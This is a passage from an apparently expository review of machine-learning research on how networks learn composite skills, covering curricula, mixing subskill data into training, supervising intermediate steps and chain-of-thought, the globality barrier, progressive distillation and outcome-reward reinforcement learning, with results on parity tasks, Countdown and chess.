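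Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems from easy to hard. They trained several models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, and tested them on harder problems than those in training. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama 3.2 1B solved 3 percent before training, 27 percent after reinforcement learning in random order, and 28 percent after reinforcement learning in easy-to-hard order.

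A likely reason is that these models had easy problems to start from in any order. Llama 3.2 1B solved 95 percent of one-step problems before training, and the random mixture included such problems from the beginning. Mordig and colleagues also compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so a curriculum could still have made the models learn faster before that point.

### Why broad datasets often need no curriculum

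A dataset with many levels of difficulty can provide much of a curriculum's benefit without anyone sorting it. Easy examples can train the components that hard examples need while the hard ones give a weak or inconsistent signal. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), networks trained on a mixture of difficulty levels improved on the easier levels first.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, found a similar effect with photographs. Networks of similar design learned to classify the images in much the same order, even though the training order was random. On standard benchmarks, across more than 25,000 training runs, starting with easy images, hard images or a random subset gave about the same final accuracy as ordinary training.

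Easy-first training did help when Wu and colleagues cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352. It also helped when some labels were wrong, probably because mislabelled images tend to look difficult and so come later.

In language-model pretraining, curricula also help more early in training than later. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (*Beyond Random Sampling*, 2025) trained models with 500 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens in different orders. Most easy-to-hard orders beat random order for about the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Across their wider set of curricula, the successful ones matched random training's best accuracy in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps. Starting with a curriculum and then switching to random order improved results by up to 3.5 percent. These are the best results from many combinations of difficulty measure and schedule, so a developer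 who had to choose one in advance should expect smaller gains.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The models went through the same sequence of training phases with every data order they analysed. Curricula made training more stable in the smallest models, but the differences had narrowed once models reached 410 million parameters. In a small model, reversing one of the curricula removed much of its advantage in accuracy. But sorting the text also changed when the model saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to difficulty alone.

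These pretraining studies are a weak test of whether parts should come before wholes, because they sorted text by properties such as readability, vocabulary and verb variety. Text that is easy to read can still require a long chain of lookups, and rare words in a text don't necessarily mean that it requires a composite skill.

### When the order itself matters

The order of training examples can matter even when the set is fixed, if hard examples drown out the signal from easy ones. This happens with parity when sparse inputs are rare. Hard examples can also lead a network towards the wrong solution, such as memorising answers. This may be why Yao and colleagues' models needed far fewer four-hop questions when trained in stages than when trained on a mixture.

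Training only on hard examples at the end of a curriculum may erase what the network learned from easy ones. Ding and Ye (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on three tasks. They compared a strict curriculum, random order, and a curriculum in which half the examples at each stage came from all difficulty levels.

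| Task | Strict curriculum | Half mixed | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| School mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

To explain the differences, they measured how much a training step on one level should reduce the loss on another. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for levels i and j, the benefit to level i from training on level j, relative to training on level i itself, is

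(gᵢ · gⱼ)/(gᵢ · gᵢ).

A value of 1 means training on level j helps level i as much as training on level i itself, and a negative value means it makes performance on level i worse. For Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles continued to help with the easier ones, so the strict curriculum could safely stop training on them. The benefit was much weaker for mathematics and programming, where the model needed continued training on the easier levels.

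The measure does not explain why a half-mixed curriculum was best for mathematics and random order for programming, since the benefit was weak in both. But when Ding and Ye used the measure to adjust the mixture during training, accuracy rose to 23.1 percent on Sudoku, 42.8 percent on mathematics and 61.9 percent on programming, higher than with any fixed schedule.

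## Adding subskill data to the training mixture

Shuffling examples of a subskill in with the composite examples is often enough, without anyone having to choose an order as they would for a curriculum. The network tends to learn the subskill first because the subskill has a usable gradient signal from the start. The network then has less left to learn for the composite skill.

### A signal that does not wait for the other parts

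The five-factor product model shows how large the effect can be. With all factors starting at 0.1 and training only on their product, the plateau lasts 333 time units. Now give each factor a task of its own, with loss ½(1 − a)². If each of these tasks takes up a share s of the data and composite examples make up the share c, every factor follows

da/dt = s(1 − a) + c a⁴(1 − a⁵).

At the start, the composite term is only 0.0001c, while the subskill term is 0.9s and does not depend on the other factors.

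| Composite share | Share of each subskill | Time until the product reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 333 |
| 90% | 2% | 20 |
| 50% | 10% | 8 |

Giving each subskill even 2 percent of the data makes the wait about 17 times shorter. If only one of the five factors has its own task, with 10 percent of the data, the wait is still only about 64 units, because the model then has to learn a product of four factors instead of five.

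The model optimistically assumes that the subskill task trains the same component that the composite skill uses, whereas a real network might learn a separate component for each.

### A 16-bit parity made of four smaller ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with a task they call compositional multitask sparse parity. The input has 64 random bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a subtask, which is the parity of four hidden bits that no other subtask uses. When all four control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of all 16 hidden bits.

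There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to learn the parity of those four results.

The researchers trained small networks with Adam. In one condition, every batch contained 2,000 examples of each subtask and 2,000 composites. These networks learned the subtasks first, and 27 of 40 then learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million. In the other condition, batches contained only the 2,000 composites, and none of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples. These networks saw the same number of composites per step and trained for five times as many steps, so a shortage of composites can't explain the failure.

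Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. To test the role of depth, they also trained networks with a single hidden layer on the full mixture:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 27 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 16 of 40 |

The last network has about as many parameters as the first. The gap between 27 and 19 could be due to chance, but the deeper networks also learned much faster.

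Many networks with one hidden layer also succeeded, even though they have no second layer in which to combine finished parities, so depth is not the whole explanation. The subtasks may also help by revealing which 16 bits matter. In staircase theory's terms, they reduce the number of bits the network has to find at once from 16 to four.

Subskill data may matter more for forming a circuit than for keeping it. In a smaller version of the task, a network kept its composite skill through 10,000 more training steps on composites alone, even with a penalty that removed many of its connections.

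Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can train a specialised AI system on narrow data alone. They describe their task as fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

### One skill starts when another ends

In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small network reads 32 bits and gives three answers for every input: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to improve on the parity of all four right after it had perfected the other two. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

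The timing alone does not show that the third skill used the others. Two unrelated parities were also learned one after the other when one was ten times as common. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, probably because Adam scales its updates, which lets a rarer skill be learned faster once the common skill's large gradients disappear.

Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the third answer with the parity of four different bits. The network learned the new parity much later than the original, although it was as common and involved as many bits. The first two skills must have helped the network learn the original third one.

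They describe such sequences with what they call the Resource model. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls to 0. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η Bᵢ pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀),

where pᵢ is how often the skill occurs, η sets the overall speed, and N₀ stands for training effort that benefits no skill. Bᵢ is close to 0 until the network has learned the skill's prerequisites and close to 1 afterwards. The sum in the denominator represents competition, so the remaining skills speed up as others finish.

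The model predicts that dependencies between skills can affect the order of learning more than frequency does. In a simulated chain of three skills, the network learns them in chain order even though the first is the rarest and the last is the most common. The equation implies that adding examples of a composite skill while a prerequisite is missing slows learning of the prerequisite, because the unlearned composite makes the denominator larger. Adding examples of the missing prerequisite helps.

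However, the researchers fitted the model to what they saw. They chose Bᵢ to express a dependency they already knew about. To match the learning curve for the parity of four different bits, they had to raise a frequency setting in the model about eighteenfold partway through, although the data had not changed.

### The proportions can change the order

The training mixture can also affect whether a network learns the parts first. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) showed this in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* with a task they call hierarchical sparse parity. Each parent skill is the parity of two hidden bits. Each child skill has its own two-bit parity and combines it with the parent's answer through NAND, which gives "no" only if both are "yes". The input specifies which skill to perform but not how the skills are related.

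The researchers varied how often the training data asked for a child compared with its parent, and counted how many children the network learned before their parents:

| Child examples per parent example | Children learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

Minniti and colleagues explain this by proposing that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. By this rule, the network learns a child that is five times as common as its parent before the parent if learning the child directly is less than five times as hard. The change in the table suggests that most children were between two and five times as hard to learn directly as their parents.

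It was this easy because knowing just one input to NAND lowers the loss. If that input is "no", the answer is certainly "yes". If it is "yes", the answer depends on the other input. The average loss therefore falls from 0.81 bits to 0.5, so the child's own examples provide a signal for each two-bit parity separately. With a 16-bit parity, knowing only some of the subtasks does not lower the loss. Judging by the number of candidate sets, learning the 16-bit parity directly is about 770 million times as hard as learning one of its four-bit subtasks, so no realistic mixture proportion would make the network learn it first.

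For a composite skill without partial credit, including the subskills in the mixture matters more than their exact share. When partial credit exists, a network trained mostly on composites can learn them directly. That is not necessarily a problem if the composite is the only goal. It could be a problem if later skills need to reuse the subskills, but these experiments did not test that.

The learning order is also weak evidence about what happens inside the network. At a ratio of 1.1, the network learned the parents first, but the children might still not have used them. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 skills, frequency accounted for most of the differences in learning time and each extra level added only about 14 percent, so the parents in this task are better described as helpful than as necessary.

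### Subskill mixtures in language models

Research on language models often starts from the data instead of a known circuit. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a skills graph by experiment. The graph has an edge from skill A to skill B if a model learns B from an equal mixture of A and B with no more total data than it needs when trained on B alone. This test is demanding because each example of A takes the place of an example of B.

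Models learn some skills faster when subskill data is added to the training mixture. In one task, a model with 125 million parameters had to follow a chain of statements such as "b = not y" to find a variable's value. It learned to find the third variable's value in 36 percent fewer steps when trained on the first three variables in equal parts than when trained on the third alone. Since only a third of the examples in the mixture were about the third variable, it needed about a fifth as many of those examples.

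The gains were smaller with natural text. A model learned to write questions in Spanish from a mixture that also included English questions and question answering in both languages. Its loss was 4.1 percent lower than that of a model trained only on Spanish questions, although it was trained on a quarter as many of them.

An edge in the graph does not have to represent a logical prerequisite. In three-digit addition, practice on the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit, even though the ones digit does not depend on the tens digit.

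Chen and colleagues' method, Skill-It, adjusts the mixture during training. If pᵢ is the share of skill i, Aᵢⱼ is how much it helps skill j, and Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j, the new share is proportional to

pᵢ exp(η Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Lⱼ).

A subskill thus gets more data while the model is still poor at the skills that build on it. When the goal was to learn all five positions in the chain from an unbalanced dataset, the loss on four of them plateaued under random sampling. Sampling all five equally reduced the loss on every position, and Skill-It reduced it faster. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the rare skills enough data.

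Training on a subskill can also help when a model already has some of the relevant knowledge. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned models to choose the best chess move. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 positions chose correctly 20.6 percent of the time. Adding 200,000 examples about which moves are legal and what the board looks like after a move raised this to 22.6 percent, while adding 200,000 more best-move examples raised it to 22.2 percent. Tasks such as counting pieces or copying parts of the board helped less.

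### Choosing the mixture without a known hierarchy

Nobody has a list of subskills for ordinary training text, so researchers often use sources such as books or code as a substitute. The benefits are less reliable on this kind of data. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared Skill-It and several other methods with equal sampling on six collections of text. Skill-It did better than equal sampling on five and worse on one, and no existing method beat equal sampling on all six. The methods' estimates of how much training on one source would help another were often wrong. A new method that kept re-estimating these effects during training beat equal sampling on all six, but lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only about 1 percent.

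*AutoMixer* (2025) notes that finding the data that improve a skill requires already knowing which data benefit it. To get around this, it groups data by the abilities that a model shows at different points in training. *R&B* (2025) regroups the data and avoids testing each skill separately. It reports results at least as good as those of earlier methods, with about a hundredth of the extra computation. For fine-tuning, *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) sets the mixture proportions from a graph of how tasks relate, using models trained on one task each.

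*MASS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a graph of 46,490 skills to select mathematical texts for training. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on the selected texts scored 3.3 to 5.9 percent higher than models trained on the full datasets. But an edge in this graph means only that two skills occur in the same problem, not that one helps a model learn the other. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing texts rich in common skills than for teaching prerequisites.

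### Where subskill data did not help

Some ways of dividing the data have no useful structure. When Chen, Roberts and colleagues divided a set of instructions by type, nearly every type helped every other, and balancing them lowered the loss by only 0.007. When they divided legal texts by source, almost no source helped another, so the best way to learn one was to train on it alone.

Data for one skill can also interfere with another. *CausalMix* (2026) reports conflicts between data for teaching facts and data for teaching complex reasoning. In the chess experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model learned from positions in a compact notation. The extra tasks improved its moves in that notation but cut its accuracy from 15.2 to 7.7 percent when the same positions appeared as board diagrams.

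Even the right subskills can fail to help when the data are shuffled. Mixing in shorter questions did not reduce the number of four-hop questions that Yao and colleagues' models needed, possibly because the models memorised answers first. The parity networks had less opportunity to memorise because the supply of random inputs was practically endless.

Subskill data usually cannot replace composite data either. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions that combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. They trained one version only on the two subskills (recalling facts and reading them from the prompt) and another only on composite questions.

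| Training data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subskills only | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Composites only | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained only on subskills rarely combined them, although it did slightly better when a relation was new. Cheng and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on composites. The model that started with subskills improved greatly and handled new relations much better than the one that started with composites, which gained almost nothing. Models that had learned only one of the two subskills did not generalise as well.

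## Supervising the intermediate steps

Curricula and subskill data can shorten a plateau by changing which inputs a network sees. Another way is to keep the same inputs but give the network more feedback on each one, such as the correct result of every intermediate step.

Gülçehre and Bengio tried this in *Knowledge Matters* (2016, first released in 2013), using black-and-white images that each contained three shapes, rotated and scaled at random. The network had to tell whether all three shapes were of the same kind. Its lower part processed each of 64 patches of the image separately, and its upper part combined the results. In one version, the lower part first learned from hints about what kind of shape, if any, each patch contained. The upper part then learned the final answer from the lower part's output. In the other version, both parts trained together on the final answer alone.

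| Training images | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Guessing gives an error of 50 percent, and most of the standard methods tested did little better. The final comparison was easy to learn by itself. A network given the kinds of shape as input learned it perfectly after very few passes through the data.

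The hints helped but were not necessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task without them, using a small ordinary network and newer training methods such as Adam. They also found that one of the original networks that had seemed unable to learn the task began to improve after more than 1,000 passes through the data, so some of the apparent failure was a very long plateau.

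### A parity written out in steps

A language model can receive hints as text. Each training example contains the question, then the intermediate results, then the answer, and the model learns to predict everything after the question. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

Suppose the answer is the parity of bits 3, 8, 20 and 41 out of 50, and bits 3, 20 and 41 are on. The text could contain these steps:

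| Step | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bit 3 (on) and bit 8 (off) | odd |
| 2 | Step 1 (odd) and bit 20 (on) | even |
| 3 | Step 2 (even) and bit 41 (on) | odd |

A network trained only on the final answer has to find the right set of four bits among 230,300. A network also trained on the intermediate steps has to find the right pair three times, from 1,225 possible pairs in step 1 and, because earlier results count as extra inputs, 1,275 in step 2 and 1,326 in step 3. A parity of k bits takes k − 1 steps, so the number of searches grows only linearly with k. The steps can also form a tree, in which one step combines bits 3 and 8, another combines bits 20 and 41, and the last combines their results.

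During training, the network usually receives the correct earlier steps, even if it would have got them wrong. This practice, called teacher forcing, lets the network learn step 3 before steps 1 and 2. In the product model, it corresponds to fixing all the other factors at 1 while each factor learns. Smeared keys helped induction heads form in a similar way, and Muşat's transformers learned long chains of lookups only when they were also trained to output the intermediate items.

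After training, the network has to rely on its own earlier steps, so a mistake can spread. But the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. If each of 31 steps fails once in 1,000 times, the answer is wrong at most 3.1 percent of the time.

### What the theorems prove

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) uses this bound in the first proof that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. The task is to compute the parity of half of d bits, with the intermediate steps arranged as a tree. With teacher forcing, the network learns the task with a number of examples and training steps polynomial in d. The proof uses a very wide recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, and trains only the weights that carry information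 from one symbol to the next. Without the intermediate results, the error very probably stays near 50 percent unless the number of updates is exponential in d. This negative result applies to gradient descent on the average loss, not to SGD.

The positive result extends to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A circuit with polynomially many logic gates can compute such a function, and the training text lists the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early Google language model, on 32-bit inputs. It easily learned the parity of half the bits when trained with the intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

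*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single large gradient update, given slightly more than d² examples. The attention weights start at zero, so each step at first attends equally to everything before it. If bits are written as −1 and 1, the product of a step's correct result and its two inputs is always 1, while the product of that result and any other two earlier positions averages nearly zero across the examples. The gradient is therefore largest for the two positions that the step should combine.

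The proof leaves the network little else to learn, because attention depends only on position and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity. The matching lower bound is also fairly weak. It assumes that the gradients contain small worst-case errors. Under that assumption, training with about d^(11+ε) examples and no intermediate results needs more than roughly d^(ε/4) steps. This bound becomes exponential only when the number of examples is exponential too.

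Kim and Suzuki also studied training in which the loss still compares every step with the correct one, but the network uses its own earlier steps, so early mistakes corrupt later ones. They added a filter that blocks a step while the results it depends on are still uninformative. With this filter and a few other changes, the network learns one level of the tree per update, so a parity of 32 bits takes five updates.

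In a more ordinary training run on 64-bit inputs, a network trained only on the final answer failed to learn a parity of 32 bits. A network that used its own unfiltered steps got better at some of them but never at the final answer. Teacher forcing and the filter both solved the task, and with the filter the loss fell in visible stages.

Large networks often fail to learn tasks that they could in principle represent. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent a parity of k out of n bits without written steps, but needs a number of examples exponential in k to learn it. With written steps, about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. These theorems assume that k is only slightly smaller than n. The exponential lower bound also assumes that training uses less memory than about nk and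 makes only a fixed number of passes through the data.

Given the previous result, each result in the chain depends on only one new bit. The output layers learn this correlation while attention is still uniform, and attention then gets a gradient towards the right bit. In experiments with 100 input bits, one-layer transformers learned parities of 20 to 100 bits when trained with the intermediate steps. Without those steps, they did not learn parities of four or more bits within the budget of training examples.

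The condition on repeated passes matters in practice. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on a parity of 6 out of 20 bits, reusing the same 10,000 examples. Nearly all of the transformers learned the parity within 1,000 passes without written steps, while five passes were enough with them.

### The globality barrier

Other tasks share parity's property that a few parts of the input reveal nothing about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes such tasks by their globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with a count of how often each token appears in the whole input, give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. A parity of k bits has globality degree k, as long as those k bits make up no more than half of the input.

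In the paper's main example, the input lists the links between 2n points. The points form either one large ring or two rings of n points each, and the network has to tell whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when n was 7 or more.

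Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved that gradient descent on the average loss, with limited precision or added noise, fails to learn a version of the task with one or three rings.

Giving the network space to write before it answers does not remove this barrier if the loss depends only on the answer. An untrained network fills the space with text that contains no useful information about the rings. Changing one token of that text hardly affects how well the network predicts the answer, because the network has not learned to use the text. So the gradient gives almost no indication of what to write. Writing a useful step and using it are again two parts that help only together. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to this kind of scratchpad.

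A scratchpad does help if the training examples show what to write. For the rings, the network can write down the path from one of the two points, one point at a time, which lowers the globality degree to 3. For parity, writing down the running result lowers the degree to 2. Transformers learned both tasks easily this way.

However, the network can overfit to the number of steps in its training examples. After training on 6-step paths among 24 points, it failed on 12-step paths, also among 24 points. Abbe and colleagues solve this with an inductive scratchpad, which hides all the written steps except the latest and renumbers the positions. Every step then has the same form, so the network has to learn only one rule for getting from the current step to the next.

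With an inductive scratchpad, the network could follow longer paths than those it was trained on. Networks trained on parity inputs of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and networks trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. Writing the numbers in a less natural format extended addition from 4 digits to 26.

### Learning from a half-trained teacher

When nobody knows the intermediate steps, a network that has already learned the task can sometimes supply a similar signal. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a half-trained teacher can be more useful than a fully trained one.

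The teacher had 50,000 neurons and learned a parity of 6 out of 100 bits after about 10 million steps. The student, with only 100 neurons, trained for a million steps on one earlier snapshot of the teacher and then on the finished teacher. The researchers tried snapshots from the beginning, middle and end of the teacher's sudden rise in accuracy. The student reached 100 percent accuracy only with the snapshot from the middle.

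In the middle of the rise, the teacher's output looks roughly like

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₆x₆ + terms that multiply several bits,

where x₁ to x₆ are the hidden bits. The terms for the other 94 bits are much smaller. The student can therefore find the hidden bits one at a time, although the true parity has no correlation with any of them. The researchers made the teacher's outputs almost as definite as true labels, so most of this signal must have come from which inputs the teacher got wrong. A finished teacher makes too few mistakes to reveal much.

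Panigrahi and colleagues proved that a two-layer student needs about 2ᵏd² examples to learn a parity of k out of d bits this way, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the desired accuracy. Learning from the labels needs at least about dᵏ⁻¹ examples. For 6 bits out of 100, these formulas give 640,000 and 10 billion. The proof uses large batches and two separate stages of training, unlike the experiments.

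They found a similar pattern in language models that fill in missing words. Midway through its fastest drop in loss, the teacher relied most on nearby words, and students trained on a series of its snapshots became more accurate. The method doesn't avoid the plateau altogether, because someone still has to train the teacher through it.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning often gives no feedback on individual steps. The model writes its own solution and receives a reward if the final answer is right. As in the analysis of shaping, if all k steps must be right and each is right with probability p, the chance of a reward is only pᵏ.

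If the steps have different probabilities of success, the expected reward is p₁p₂…pₖ. Its slope with respect to p₁ is p₂p₃…pₖ, so the signal for each step is proportional to the probability that all the others succeed, as in the product model. The main difference is that a language model's pretraining may already have made most of the steps fairly reliable, whereas a network that starts from random weights faces the globality barrier.

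A single weak step can still hold back all the others. If five steps succeed 90 percent of the time and a sixth succeeds 5 percent of the time, the model earns a reward in 3 percent of attempts. Giving it one of the easy steps as a hint barely changes this, but giving it the hard step raises the rate to 59 percent. In an example from *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), hints that covered the first half of a solution missed the critical step, and the success rate over 16 attempts was 6.2 percent. With the same number of hints, chosen to include that step, the rate was 43.8 percent.

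### Can reinforcement learning combine known skills?

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this question with the number game Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 give 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. Nearly all the reward depended on a correct final expression.

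The models also improved on larger puzzles. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles. In another experiment, the researchers removed from the training data all puzzles with the pattern A/B + C and its extensions to four numbers. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns. It could already write them before training but rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so it seems to have mainly learned when to use them.

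Some combinations were harder to learn than others. When the smallest model divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), its expression was correct 88 percent of the time. When it divided a single number by an expression containing three, as in A/(B − C/D), this fell to 61 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the second pattern is harder because the model has to commit to the division before it has written the divisor.

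Other studies disagree about whether a model must already have some practice at combining skills. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. *Select and Improve* tested models on chains of algebra problems in which each part used the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the models had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without any such examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate parts.

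One possible explanation is that the models in these studies started with different chances of success. Even if a model is good at each of two parts, training can reinforce the correct connection between them only if the model sometimes makes that connection and is rewarded for it.

The training problems also have to require combining the skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills could fail to teach a model to combine them. This fits Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which a model needed both the subskills and further training on composites.

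*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* found simple examples necessary, probably because they provide early rewards. Even an unreliable model sometimes solves a problem with only one or two steps left, and what it learns from the reward makes it more likely to solve longer problems.

### The price of intermediate steps

Step-by-step supervision works best when someone already knows how to solve the problem. To apply Wies and colleagues' general theorem, a trainer would need the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the function. Someone with that circuit could run it instead of training a model, although Abbe and colleagues note that learning the function might still give a model useful internal features. It is an open question whether labels for only a few steps could bring a similar advantage. Rewarding only the answer requires no knowledge of the steps, but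 it can take a huge number of attempts.

A network that learns with written steps may also come to need them. Kim and Suzuki's transformer combines only two bits each time it runs, so it can't produce a longer parity in one pass. Wen and colleagues' transformer could represent the whole parity without steps, but training on a chain of steps teaches it to attend to one hidden bit at a time. Balesni and colleagues saw a similar limitation in larger language models, which could combine two separately learned facts only by writing out the steps. Gülçehre and Bengio's hints did not create this dependence, because the hints trained a hidden part of the network, and the network could still answer in a single pass.
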